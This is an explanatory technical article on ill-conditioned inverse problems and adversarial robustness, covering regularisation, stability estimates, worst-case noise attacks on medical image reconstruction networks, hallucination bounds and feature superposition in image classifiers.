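With exact data, the decoder is always right. But an attacker who adds 0.01 to x₁ moves both answers by 0.5, a total shift of 0.71. Random noise of length 0.01 typically moves the answer by only about 0.01, so random tests would miss this weakness too. Replacing the decoder with least squares over all 10,000 sensors cuts the worst shift from 0.71 to 0.01 without new measurements.

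These two systems are hard to tell apart from their outputs alone, because both are exact on clean data, resist random noise, and move by 0.71 under attack. But the observations of the two channels are 0.02 apart in the first system and 1.41 apart in the second. An examiner can measure this distance to learn whether a better decoder could help.

Fawzi and colleagues give a classification example in which the vulnerability comes from the classifier. One class of images contains a single vertical line and the other a single horizontal line. The first class is also very slightly brighter overall, and the second very slightly darker. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly, but only by using the brightness. In the version with 2 × 2 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.05 per pixel, the shortest change that fools the most robust accurate linear classifier has length 0.1. Images from opposite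 classes are about 1.43 apart, so a classifier that assigns each image the class of the closest known image could withstand any change shorter than about 0.71. Fawzi and colleagues show that a quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line, and that fooling it takes a clearly visible change.

They also proved that when the two classes are equally common and their average images are close together, every accurate linear classifier is easy to fool. The proof covers only linear classifiers. Averages can be close even when no image in one class resembles any image in the other, as with the lines, so finding that two channels have similar average representations is not enough to show that the problem is ill-conditioned. Learned decoders need separate testing because, as Auras and colleagues point out, learning can improve reconstructions without guaranteeing stability.

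### The price of Tikhonov regularisation

The standard way to limit noise amplification is Tikhonov regularisation. Instead of only matching the readings, the decoder also keeps the recovered signal small. It picks the strengths s that minimise

‖As − x‖² + α‖s‖²

where A is the matrix with columns a₁ and a₂, ‖·‖ is length, and α is a positive number that sets how strongly the decoder favours small answers. In the direction with singular value σ, this decoder multiplies the observation by σ/(σ² + α), where least squares would multiply it by 1/σ. *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) writes α² where this formula has α, so a setting of 0.01 here corresponds to 0.1 there.

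With α = 0.01, the amplification in the weak direction falls from 71 to 0.0141/(0.0002 + 0.01) ≈ 1.4. The attacker's noise of length 0.01 now causes an error of only about 0.014. But the same formula applies to the signal. The share of the weak component that survives is

σ²/(σ² + α) = 0.0002/0.0102 ≈ 2%

Tikhonov regularisation keeps more than 99% of the signal in the strong direction. If only the first channel is active, at strength 1 and with no noise, the decoder returns about 0.51 for the first channel and 0.49 for the second. That is an error of about 0.69, nearly as much as the attack could cause without regularisation. An attack can add to this error, bringing it to 0.71. Regularisation steadies the output mostly by making the decoder give nearly the same answer whichever channel is active.

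A smaller α loses less of the signal and lets through more noise. With α = 0.001, the noise error is about 0.12 and 17% of the weak component survives. With α = 0.0001, the figures are 0.47 and 67%. The noise and the signal in the weak direction always shrink by the same factor, so an attacker who could make the two channels tie before regularization can still do so with the same noise. *Computational methods for large-scale inverse problems* (2021) describes the usual compromise between an α so small that it leaves noise in the solution and one so large that it smooths away real detail. Another common method, truncated singular value decomposition, drops every direction whose singular value is below a threshold. Here it would keep the sum of the two channels and discard the difference.

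Regularisation helps when the true signal has only a small component in the weak direction. If the channels' strengths never differed by more than 0.01, Tikhonov regularisation with α = 0.01 would lose at most 0.007 of the weak component and let through 0.014 of noise, so the total error in that direction would be at most about 0.02. In medical imaging, knowing that the picture is smooth can help in a similar way. But assuming that the channels' strengths are close is of little use for telling the channels apart, because the decoder has to recover the difference between them.

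An attacker also makes it harder to choose α. A common method, the discrepancy principle, picks the largest α for which the recovered signal still fits the observation to within slightly more than the noise level. This requires a bound on the noise. Other rules estimate the noise from the observation alone. Clason presents a theorem by Bakushinskii showing that, if the exact inverse is discontinuous, no such rule can guarantee convergence to the right answer for every possible error as the noise shrinks. These rules often work in practice because ordinary errors look random and seldom resemble the output of the forward map, but an attacker can choose an error that does, as in the halfway observation. The theorem does not strictly apply to a finite system like the two-channel example, but the example shows how estimating noise from a poor fit can fail.

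### Lipschitz, Hölder and logarithmic stability

Many inverse problems have infinitely many unknowns, such as the value of a quantity at every point in a body. Singular values can then get arbitrarily close to zero, so the amplification may have no upper limit. Mathematicians instead look for a stability estimate, which is an upper bound, as a function of δ, on how far apart two signals can be if their observations differ by at most δ. It usually requires limits on the signals, such as a bound on their size or smoothness.

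Stability is Lipschitz if the bound is Cδ for some constant C. It is Hölder if the bound is Cδ^θ with θ between 0 and 1, and logarithmic if the bound is C/|log δ|^β with β greater than 0. The table shows these bounds for C = 1, θ = ½ and β = 1, with natural logarithms.

| Difference between observations | Lipschitz | Hölder | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
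| 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.054 |

With logarithmic stability, measurements a million times more accurate reduce the bound only from 0.22 to 0.054.

The two-channel example has Lipschitz stability with C ≈ 71. Every recoverable linear problem with finitely many unknowns has Lipschitz stability, so only the size of C matters for these problems.

Differentiation shows how limits on the signal produce Hölder stability. Clason calculates the singular values for this problem as 2/((2n − 1)π) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, which fall slowly, roughly as 1/n. Suppose the difference between two candidate signals has a second derivative of size at most ρ and meets certain conditions at the ends of the interval. If their observations differ by at most δ, the signals differ by at most δ^(2/3)ρ^(1/3). With δ = 0.001 and ρ = 1, that is 0.01. An attacker can still cause an error larger than the noise, but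 the bound on the second derivative prevents them from using the rapid ripples that made differentiation so sensitive to noise.

Clason warns that when the singular values fall exponentially, the solution can usually be only a very rough approximation. The best-known example of such weak stability is the Calderón problem, which is to work out the electrical conductivity at every point inside a body from voltages and currents on its surface. It is the mathematical basis of electrical impedance tomography, a form of medical imaging. The forward map takes the conductivity to a complete record of how much current flows out of each part of the surface for every possible pattern of surface voltages. Mathematicians have proved that in three or more dimensions this record determines the conductivity uniquely, provided the conductivity is regular enough.

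*On instability mechanisms for inverse problems* (Koch, Rüland and Salo, 2020) surveys what happens when the record contains errors. In 1988, Giovanni Alessandrini proved a logarithmic stability estimate for the problem. In the version for a closely related equation with a bounded unknown, the error in the recovered unknown in n dimensions is at most a constant times 1/|log δ|^(2/(n+2)), where δ is the measurement error. In three dimensions the exponent is 2/5, so halving the bound requires multiplying |log δ| by about 5.7. Measurements accurate to 2 decimal places would have to become accurate to more than 11.

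In 2001, Niculae Mandache showed that the logarithm is unavoidable, so the weak estimate is not just the result of a weak proof. For every sufficiently small ε, there are two smooth unknowns that differ by ε at some point although their surface measurements differ by at most exp(−Cε^(−γ)), where C and γ are positive constants. The difference in measurements shrinks so fast as ε decreases that no Lipschitz or Hölder estimate can hold. Rüland and Salo (2017), in *Exponential instability in the fractional Calderón problem*, therefore describe Alessandrini's results as optimal. They are optimal in the sense that no estimate can be better than logarithmic, though the best exponent is a separate question.

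Mandache's proof works by counting. It takes a huge collection of smooth unknowns that are all at least ε apart. The forward map compresses their surface measurements so much that fewer tiny balls than there are unknowns can contain them all. At least two unknowns must then have measurements in the same ball. The original proof relied on the symmetry of a round body, but Koch and colleagues show that the instability persists in bodies with rough boundaries and irregular materials. They attribute it to strong compression by the forward map, which is also what a small singular value produces in the two-channel example.

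Missing measurements can weaken stability further. When only part of the surface is accessible, some known estimates are double logarithmic, meaning the bound depends on the logarithm of a logarithm. *Single-logarithmic stability for the Calderón problem with local data* (Alessandrini and Kim, 2012) recovers a single logarithm by assuming that the conductivity near the surface is known. *Stability in the anisotropic Calderón problem for Painlevé-Liouville Riemannian manifolds* (2026) proves a rate between single and double logarithmic for regions that approach the inaccessible part of the boundary slowly enough. Stability also improves when the unknown has only finitely many adjustable parameters, but it worsens as the number of parameters grows.

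### Four predictions

If ill-conditioning explains why a system confuses two channels under attack, four things should be true.

1. Aimed changes do far more harm than random changes of the same size. In the two-channel example the shifts are 0.71 and 0.007. This prediction is easy to test but is weak evidence, because well-conditioned systems with many inputs show a similar ratio, and so do unstable decoders.

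2. Harm grows as the channels' representations draw together. For two directions of length 1 with inner product c between 0 and 1, the largest noise amplification is 1/√(1 − c). It is 1 when c = 0, about 3.2 when c = 0.9, 10 when c = 0.99 and 71 when c = 0.9998. An examiner can compare pairs of channels at different distances, or change the distance and see whether the harm follows.

3. Successful attacks lie along the weak directions. In the example, the most harmful noise points along a₁ − a₂. A random direction among 10,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with this one, so a cosine close to 1 would be hard to explain by chance. With the decoder that used two sensors, by contrast, an attacker can succeed by changing one sensor, and that change has a cosine of at most about 0.014 with the direction separating the channels.

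4. An independent measurement helps more than a cleverer decoder. No decoder can bring the worst error in the example below 0.71, but a sensor that responds differently to the two channels can raise the smallest singular value. If a new decoder removes most of the harm while the observations stay the same, as it did in the system with perpendicular channels, the original decoder was at fault.

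## Testing a learned decoder against small worst-case changes

Least squares has a formula for how much it amplifies noise, but a trained neural network doesn't, so the examiner has to search for harmful noise by experiment. Medical imaging is the best setting for this because the forward map is known from physics. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records coefficients of the image's Fourier transform, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image. A computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much X-ray the body absorbs along many lines. The examiner can calculate the exact length of the attacker's noise in the space of measurements and compare each reconstruction with the true image. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) points out that medical imaging typically has no attacker. The worst case still shows how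 far a reconstruction could go wrong.

Measurements take time and can harm the patient, so scanners often take fewer of them than the image has pixels. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an MRI image with 65,536 pixels and 16,384 measurements. The null space then has 49,152 dimensions, so the scan fails the first check for arbitrary images, and the decoder has to rely on outside knowledge of what bodies look like. Different realistic images may still give different measurements, and the examiner then needs to know how different those measurements are.

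### Two images with nearly equal measurements

Let A be the forward map, Ψ the decoder, and x and x′ two images. Suppose that the two sets of measurements are at most η apart, and that the decoder recovers each image from its exact measurements with an error below η:

‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ η
‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ < η
‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ < η

The local Lipschitz constant of a decoder at an observation is the largest factor by which it multiplies a change in that observation, among all changes up to a chosen size. It extends the idea of noise amplification to decoders that are not linear. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for changes up to size η, this constant at Ax is greater than

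(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. The distance ‖x − x′‖ is at most the sum of the distances from x to its reconstruction Ψ(Ax), from Ψ(Ax) to Ψ(Ax′), and from Ψ(Ax′) to x′. The first and last distances are each less than η, so the middle one is greater than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. The observations Ax and Ax′ are at most η apart, so dividing the change in the decoder's output by the change in its input gives the bound.

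Suppose, for illustration, that two patients' scans differ only by a tumour. The tumour changes the image by a detail of length 0.4 but changes the measurements by only 0.0056. If a decoder recovers the images with and without the tumour to within 0.0056, its local Lipschitz constant is at least

(0.4 − 2 × 0.0056) / 0.0056 ≈ 69

A less accurate decoder can be more stable. If errors of 0.1 are allowed on each image, the same argument lowers the minimum noise amplification to (0.4 − 0.2)/0.0056 ≈ 36. A decoder that never amplifies noise more than tenfold must be wrong by at least 0.17 on one of the two images. If errors of 0.2 are allowed, the bound disappears, because the decoder can return the same picture for both patients, with the tumour at half its intensity.

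This problem would arise with any decoder, not just a neural network, because noise of length 0.0028 can move either patient's measurements to the same halfway point. The forward map causes the problem, as it did with the two nearly parallel channels.

The theorem also covers a different fault. Suppose x and x′ are almost the same image, and the decoder recovers x well but returns a very different image, x″, for x′. The same argument gives the same bound with x″ in place of x′. The fault here lies in the decoder alone, since similar images don't require such different outputs. A large local Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't show which fault a system has, so the examiner also has to check whether the true images were far apart.

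### False positives and false negatives

Suppose again that a decoder recovers both patients' scans accurately from exact data. Adding the noise e = A(x′ − x), of length 0.0056, to the healthy patient's measurements turns them into the other patient's measurements, so the decoder draws a tumour. Subtracting the same noise from the second patient's measurements makes the tumour vanish from the decoder's picture. The first result is a false positive and the second a false negative, but a doctor would see no sign of error in either picture.

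Because the decoder is continuous, a slight change to the patient's anatomy or to the noise changes the picture only slightly, and the false tumour remains. Gottschling and colleagues show that the decoder fails in the same way for all images in some ball around x and all noise in some ball around e. Random noise that can take any value therefore causes the failure with a probability above zero.

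They conclude that these failures are "not rare events", but this part of the theory gives weaker support than the phrase suggests. A ball in thousands of dimensions can have positive volume even though random noise almost never lands in it. They also prove that some Gaussian noise causes the failure with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but they centre that noise on e, so it amounts to the attack with a little randomness added.

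The experiments are more persuasive. Zero-mean Gaussian noise caused one MRI network, DeepMRI-net, to remove a feature from an image. Gaussian noise centred on worst-case changes computed for a different image still produced visible artefacts in another network, AUTOMAP. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare harmful noise without seeing the target scan.

### Hallucination without instability

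In image reconstruction, a hallucination is a realistic-looking detail that is absent from the true image. Even a stable decoder can hallucinate. Suppose a decoder has Lipschitz constant 1, so it never amplifies noise, and it recovers the image with the tumour to within 0.0056. The healthy patient's measurements differ from the other patient's by only 0.0056, so the decoder's outputs for the two patients differ by at most 0.0056. The healthy patient's reconstruction is therefore within 0.0112 of the image with the tumour, and it shows that tumour every time.

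Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer, and they produced it deliberately. They altered a brain scan by adding a small Mickey Mouse, which lay in the null space of the forward map, and a thumb, which changed the measurements considerably. They then trained a network, which learned to reproduce the altered scan from a fifth of the full set of measurements. When they gave it the measurements of the unaltered scan, its output included the mouse but not the thumb. In a simulated CT scan from 50 angles, another network transferred the word "SIAM" in the same way, although that detail changed the measurements slightly.

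Standard training can encourage such errors because it rewards the network for reproducing each training image exactly. Suppose two images are 0.5 apart and have identical measurements. The decoder with the smallest worst-case error returns the image halfway between them and is wrong by 0.25 on each. A network that has learned to reproduce the first image exactly is wrong by 0.5 on the second. Gottschling and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for some sets of images, any decoder that is accurate enough on its training data has a larger worst-case error than the best decoder available. They built those sets for the proof, so the theorem does not show how often real scans contain such pairs.

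### Stable recovery in compressed sensing

Missing measurements do not always make recovery unstable. Compressed sensing is a theory of recovering signals from fewer measurements than unknowns when the signals are sparse, meaning that a suitable description of each needs only a few nonzero numbers. If the forward map meets certain conditions, a decoder Ψ exists with

‖x − Ψ(y)‖ ≤ Cη

for every sparse signal x and every observation y whose noise is no longer than η, where C is a small constant.

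A standard decoder of this kind is total variation minimisation. It returns the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels among all images whose predicted measurements lie within η of the actual ones. This favours flat areas with sharp edges. According to Genzel and colleagues, it satisfies the bound above when the image changes value in only a few places and the forward map meets suitable assumptions.

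This guarantee is compatible with the theorem on nearly equal measurements because it rules out sparse images that are far apart but have nearly equal measurements. Take two sparse images whose measurements are η apart. An observation halfway between those measurements is η/2 from each, so the decoder's output must be within Cη/2 of both images, and the images can be at most Cη apart. The forward map may still give many other images the same measurements, but it can't do so for two different sparse images. In the tumour example, the images are about 71 times as far apart as their measurements, so any guarantee that covers both needs a C of at least about 71.

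Gottschling and colleagues accept that their theorem generally does not apply to decoders of this type when the forward map meets the conditions. Those conditions are strong, and real images are only approximately sparse. The researchers also cite experiments in which worst-case noise harmed sparse methods, but note that moderate ill-conditioning may have contributed to some of the results.

### The first attacks on reconstruction networks

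The theorem grew out of experiments. AUTOMAP, which appeared in *Nature* in 2018, learns the whole step from measurements to image, and its developers claimed "superior immunity to noise". Antun and several collaborators then searched for small changes that would harm AUTOMAP and other published networks, and found some that were almost too faint to see but caused severe artefacts. Some networks also failed to show small details that were absent from their training data, and taking more measurements did not always improve the images. The results, published in 2020, suggested that deep learning for image reconstruction is typically unstable.

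Genzel and colleagues object that that study computed worst-case noise only for the learned methods, so it could not show whether a classical method would have done better under an equally strong attack. They also object that it presented its results mainly as pictures, without measuring how the error grew with the noise, and that the networks seem to have been trained on data without noise.

### More than 25 networks against total variation

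Genzel, Macdonald and März therefore trained more than 25 networks themselves and attacked both the networks and total variation minimisation in the same way. They started from an image's exact measurements and searched for the noise of length at most η that made the reconstruction error largest. They repeatedly adjusted the noise in the direction that increased the error fastest, and shortened it whenever it exceeded η. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the worst result. Total variation minimisation has no simple formula to differentiate, so they wrote out the steps of its solver as one long calculation and differentiated that.

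Their networks fall into three of the types that Auras and colleagues describe. A post-processing network cleans up an image produced by a classical method. A fully learned network also learns the inversion. An unrolled network alternates between cleaning up the image and correcting it with the forward map, so that the measurements predicted from the image stay close to the real ones.

The table shows how the networks compared with total variation minimisation under worst-case noise.

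| Images and type of measurement | Measurements | Unknowns | Networks compared with total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals, random | 100 | 256 | More robust overall |
| Handwritten digits, random | 300 | 784 | Clearly more robust |
| Ellipses, simulated MRI | 10,941 | 65,536 | Similar |
| Ellipses, simulated CT | 21,780 | 65,536 | Similar |
| Knee scans, MRI | 17,178 | 102,400 | More robust |

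In every case, Genzel and colleagues found learned methods that were at least as robust as total variation minimisation. The first row is the hardest test for the networks, because compressed sensing theory guarantees that, without noise, total variation minimisation recovers those signals exactly. The CT comparison uses individual images because the attack took too much computation to repeat on many.

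Worst-case noise did much more harm than random noise of the same size, and the gap was about as large for total variation minimisation as for the networks. A large gap is therefore poor evidence of a weakness specific to learned decoders. The networks did better than total variation against random noise at medium and high levels, even though the researchers had tuned total variation to the noise.

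The two kinds of decoder failed in different ways under attack. Total variation blurred detail, added stray points and turned smooth changes into steps. The networks' pictures stayed sharp, with almost no visible error in the simulated MRI up to 3% noise, but at the highest noise levels they contained ellipses that did not belong there.

To find out where the ellipses came from, the researchers applied total variation minimisation to the measurements that had fooled an unrolled network at 8% noise, and it produced the same ellipses. In the CT test, the false shapes were already visible in the classical reconstruction given to the post-processing network. The attack had evidently put the features of an ellipse into the measurements, and the decoders reconstructed them accurately. But the noise that worked best against total variation did not fool the networks, so it exploited a weakness specific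 to that decoder. An examiner can therefore look for the source of a failure with little effort by testing one decoder's attack on another.

Similar errors can carry different risks, because a doctor can see that an image is blurred but may mistake a sharp false detail for anatomy. In the knee scans, strong attacks on the networks produced tiny vessel-like structures in the outer fat, while the central area that matters most for diagnosis remained largely intact. The error measure in these experiments adds up squared differences over the whole image, so a small lesion barely affects it. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that their search may have missed worse noise, and they do not claim that all networks are stable.

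### Why the two sets of results differ

Training noise accounts for much of the difference. Genzel and colleagues added fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training. When they trained an unrolled network on handwritten digits without it, the error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise, which did not happen with the version trained with noise. A CT network trained without noise also turned barely visible distortions into obvious artefacts.

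When the training data is exact, a network can reduce its training error by using any difference between two sets of measurements, however tiny. Noise obscures the tiny differences, so using them no longer reduces the error. Real scans don't automatically supply this noise, because researchers often make the training image from a complete scan and then delete some of that scan's measurements to create the input. The image and the remaining measurements therefore match exactly, noise included.

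Gottschling and colleagues agree that training with noise helps. Following a similar experiment, they trained three copies of an unrolled network with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, and the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable. This fits their theorem, which applies only if the decoder recovers both images accurately. A network trained with noise can avoid a steep response by giving up some detail that the measurements barely contain.

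The second factor is data consistency, meaning that applying the forward map to the reconstruction should reproduce the measurements. Genzel and colleagues found that their unrolled networks, which encourage this, were often more accurate and more robust. A consistency check can also catch a decoder that ignores part of its data. But Gottschling and colleagues point out that enforcing consistency does not prevent the failures in their theorems. In the tumour example, the two images have nearly the same measurements. The healthy image matches the other patient's measurements to within 0.0056, so a consistency check with any realistic tolerance would accept both images.

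The choice of baseline also matters, because a network can be vulnerable to small changes in its input and still do no worse than the alternative. Antun and his collaborators showed that such harmful changes exist, while Genzel and colleagues asked whether they harm networks more than they harm a method with a stability guarantee.

The choice of measurements also affects every decoder. Genzel and colleagues first sampled Fourier coefficients along lines radiating from the centre, then switched to the parallel lines used in fastMRI, the public knee-scan challenge that supplied the data. With parallel lines, both total variation and a network produced false lines under attack, even though the scan kept about 23% of the coefficients instead of 17%. They explain that parallel lines bring vertical features of the image closer to the null space. The image data also differed between the two tests,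 so the comparison is not exact. Still, two very different decoders both became less robust when the forward map changed, which is what we would expect from ill-conditioning.

### Limits on hallucination

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a hallucination the measurements permit. It uses the feasible set of an observation, which contains every realistic image that could have produced the observation with noise below a given limit. The diameter of this set is the largest distance between any two of its images. If the noise limit is 0.003 in the tumour example, the feasible set of the halfway observation contains both patients' images, so the diameter is at least 0.4.

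As with the two channels, any single answer is at least half a diameter away from one of the candidates. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a decoder returns only realistic images that fit the measurements, and its answers for an observation are close together, then it will hallucinate details of any size up to half the diameter on some image in the set. They also prove that a decoder whose answers are realistic and fit the measurements cannot add a false detail larger than the diameter. Their theorems also cover nonlinear forward maps.

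Their method for estimating the diameter needs a collection of realistic images and the forward map, but no true image for the scan in question:

1. Apply the forward map to every image in the collection.
2. Keep the images whose predicted measurements are within the noise limit of the actual measurements.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of images that remain, and take the largest.

The estimate can be too small but never too large, because the collection may lack the two most different images that fit the scan. A large estimate therefore proves that the scan is ambiguous, but an estimate may be small only because the collection has no image of the relevant tumour. Under certain assumptions about how the images are sampled, the estimate converges to the true diameter as the collection grows.

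Iagaru and colleagues warn that adding noise during training does not protect against hallucinations. This is compatible with the benefits that Genzel and colleagues measured, because training noise can remove a decoder's unnecessary sensitivity but leaves the feasible set unchanged. Shrinking that set requires better measurements, less measurement noise or a narrower range of images that count as realistic. A decoder can also return several different images that fit the data, which shows the doctor the ambiguity without resolving it.

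They also cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep learning method for MRI, applied to faster scans. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of the sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8%, and some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for signs of disease. The study changed both the scan speed and the decoder, so these figures do not show how many of the artefacts came from the decoder.

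Making a decoder's pictures more realistic can also make it less robust and less accurate. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2024) proves that if a decoder gives one fixed answer per observation, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as its pictures approach perfect realism and a perfect fit to the data. *Looks Too Good to Be True* (2024) reports that hallucinations increase as generative models produce more convincing pictures.

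Most of these results concern scans with a large null space, where the first check fails for arbitrary images. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse the same trade-off between accuracy and stability for networks on linear imaging problems that have enough measurements but are ill-conditioned. Removing blur from a photograph can be such a problem. Gottschling and colleagues' theorem also covers these problems, because it requires only that two different images have nearly equal measurements.

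### When a classifier reads the reconstruction

A hospital might pass a reconstructed scan to a second network that detects disease. Genzel and colleagues tested a simple version of this setup, in which a decoder reconstructed handwritten digits from 300 random measurements and a classifier then identified them. They attacked the whole chain by searching for measurement noise that would change the classifier's output.

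With every decoder Genzel and colleagues tried, accuracy was almost perfect at low noise and fell to zero as the noise increased. In their example, the reconstructed digit was still recognisable as a 9 when the classifier mislabelled it, so the measurements and the reconstruction had preserved the digit. This was true for total variation minimisation as well as for the networks. Genzel and colleagues suggest that classifiers are more vulnerable because their output jumps from one label to another at a boundary, whereas a reconstruction can change gradually. Random noise in training was enough to make their reconstruction networks robust, but they note that it does not remove the same vulnerability in classifiers.

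## Tracing adversarial examples to overlapping features

The classifier that mislabelled a recognisable 9 failed inside its own network, where physics does not define a forward map. One candidate is the step in which the network stores all the features it has detected in an image in a hidden state with fewer dimensions than there are features to store.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as fur or a curved edge. A common model treats the hidden state h as a sum of directions, one for each feature:

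h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input, and vᵢ is its direction, a unit vector. The strengths are the signals to recover, the hidden state is the observation, and the matrix W, whose columns are the directions, is the forward map. The later layers act as the decoder.

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks store more features than this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In one experiment, a network was given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing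 in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

When there are more features than dimensions, W always has a null space, so the first check fails if the feature strengths can take any values. Recovery then depends on sparsity, as in compressed sensing, and works best when the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out that when directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of features can produce the same hidden state.

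### How small overlaps add up

The simplest way to read feature j from the hidden state is to take the inner product with its direction:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The first term is the strength of feature j. The sum is the interference from all the other features, each of which contributes its strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and vⱼ.

Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. The direction for fur has an inner product of 0.2 with 50 of the other directions and −0.2 with the remaining 49. An ordinary image contains only a few features, say three at strength 1 and no fur. The interference with the fur readout is then at most 0.6, and usually 0.2 because the signs partly cancel. The network can remove all of it by subtracting 0.6 from the readout and replacing any negative result with zero.

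An attacker can change all 99 of the other features by 0.05 each, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 to the readout, for a total of 0.99, so the network detects fur at almost full strength. The whole change has length 0.50, which could move the readout by at most 0.50 if the directions were perpendicular. A random change of the same length would typically move it by about 0.11 in this network.

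Elhage and colleagues tested this on toy networks trained to reproduce their inputs, using attacks one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data might not help, because superposition can be the best way to reduce average error on sparse inputs. Elhage and colleagues were still reluctant to estimate how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

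### A task with a known right answer

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses a task designed to have a complete list of features and an exact rule for the right label, neither of which anyone has for a real image classifier. The input is a list of numbers divided into blocks, one for each class, and the right label is the class whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and then computes a score for each of the k classes. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate. The researchers could recalculate the right label after any attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

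If the encoder is the matrix Wₑ and the score for class c is w_c·h, the most effective change of a given length for raising class t above class s is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

A change δ to the input moves the hidden state by Wₑδ, which changes the gap between the two scores by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ. This equals the inner product of δ with Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), so for a given length of δ, the gap increases most when δ points in the direction of Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, each class's inputs entered the hidden state along nearly the same direction the network used to score that class. The best attack therefore changes each class's inputs in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s, even for classes other than s and t.

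Gradient-based attacks had an average cosine with the predicted direction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with an average of 0.00 for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula gives the gradient of the score gap in a linear network. A search that follows the gradient should therefore find that direction even if the classes do not overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also concludes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

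Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. When the hidden state had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any size tested. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. This matches the prediction that if ill-conditioning causes the harm, extra independent measurements remove it.

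A wider hidden state also gives the network more capacity. Stevinson and colleagues therefore varied the width and the number of classes separately and measured accuracy under attack.

| Width of the hidden state | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

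The number of classes cannot explain the whole pattern, although having more classes does make the task harder. Accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, but 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the overlapping classes then did not change that class's inputs.

Overlap also explained when an attack on one network would fool another. Rotating all the directions together leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks have the same best attacks if their directions differ only by a rotation. The researchers controlled the arrangement through correlations in the training data:

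- With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred.
- When a correlation linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

### Class overlap in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on datasets including CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the network computed its class scores, and varied the bottleneck's width.

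For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one entry per class. The first was each class direction's overlap with w_t − w_s, which depends only on the final layer's weights. The second was how much the pixel change raised or lowered each class's score, which depends on the whole network. They left out the source and target classes because any successful attack moves their scores in the expected directions. In one attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, the pixel change also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship.

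The table shows the results for attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

| Bottleneck width | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

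With a narrow bottleneck, the overlap between features predicts an attack's side effects well, despite the many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the scores. The prediction weakens as the bottleneck widens, and low accuracy at narrow widths does not explain this trend. In ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%.

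But the last column is hard to reconcile with overlap between classes as the main cause of vulnerability. The overlap fell by four fifths, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and it fell from 20% to 15.5% as a share of accuracy without an attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened. The figures support that argument, but they also show that something other than class overlap at the bottleneck keeps the wider networks vulnerable.

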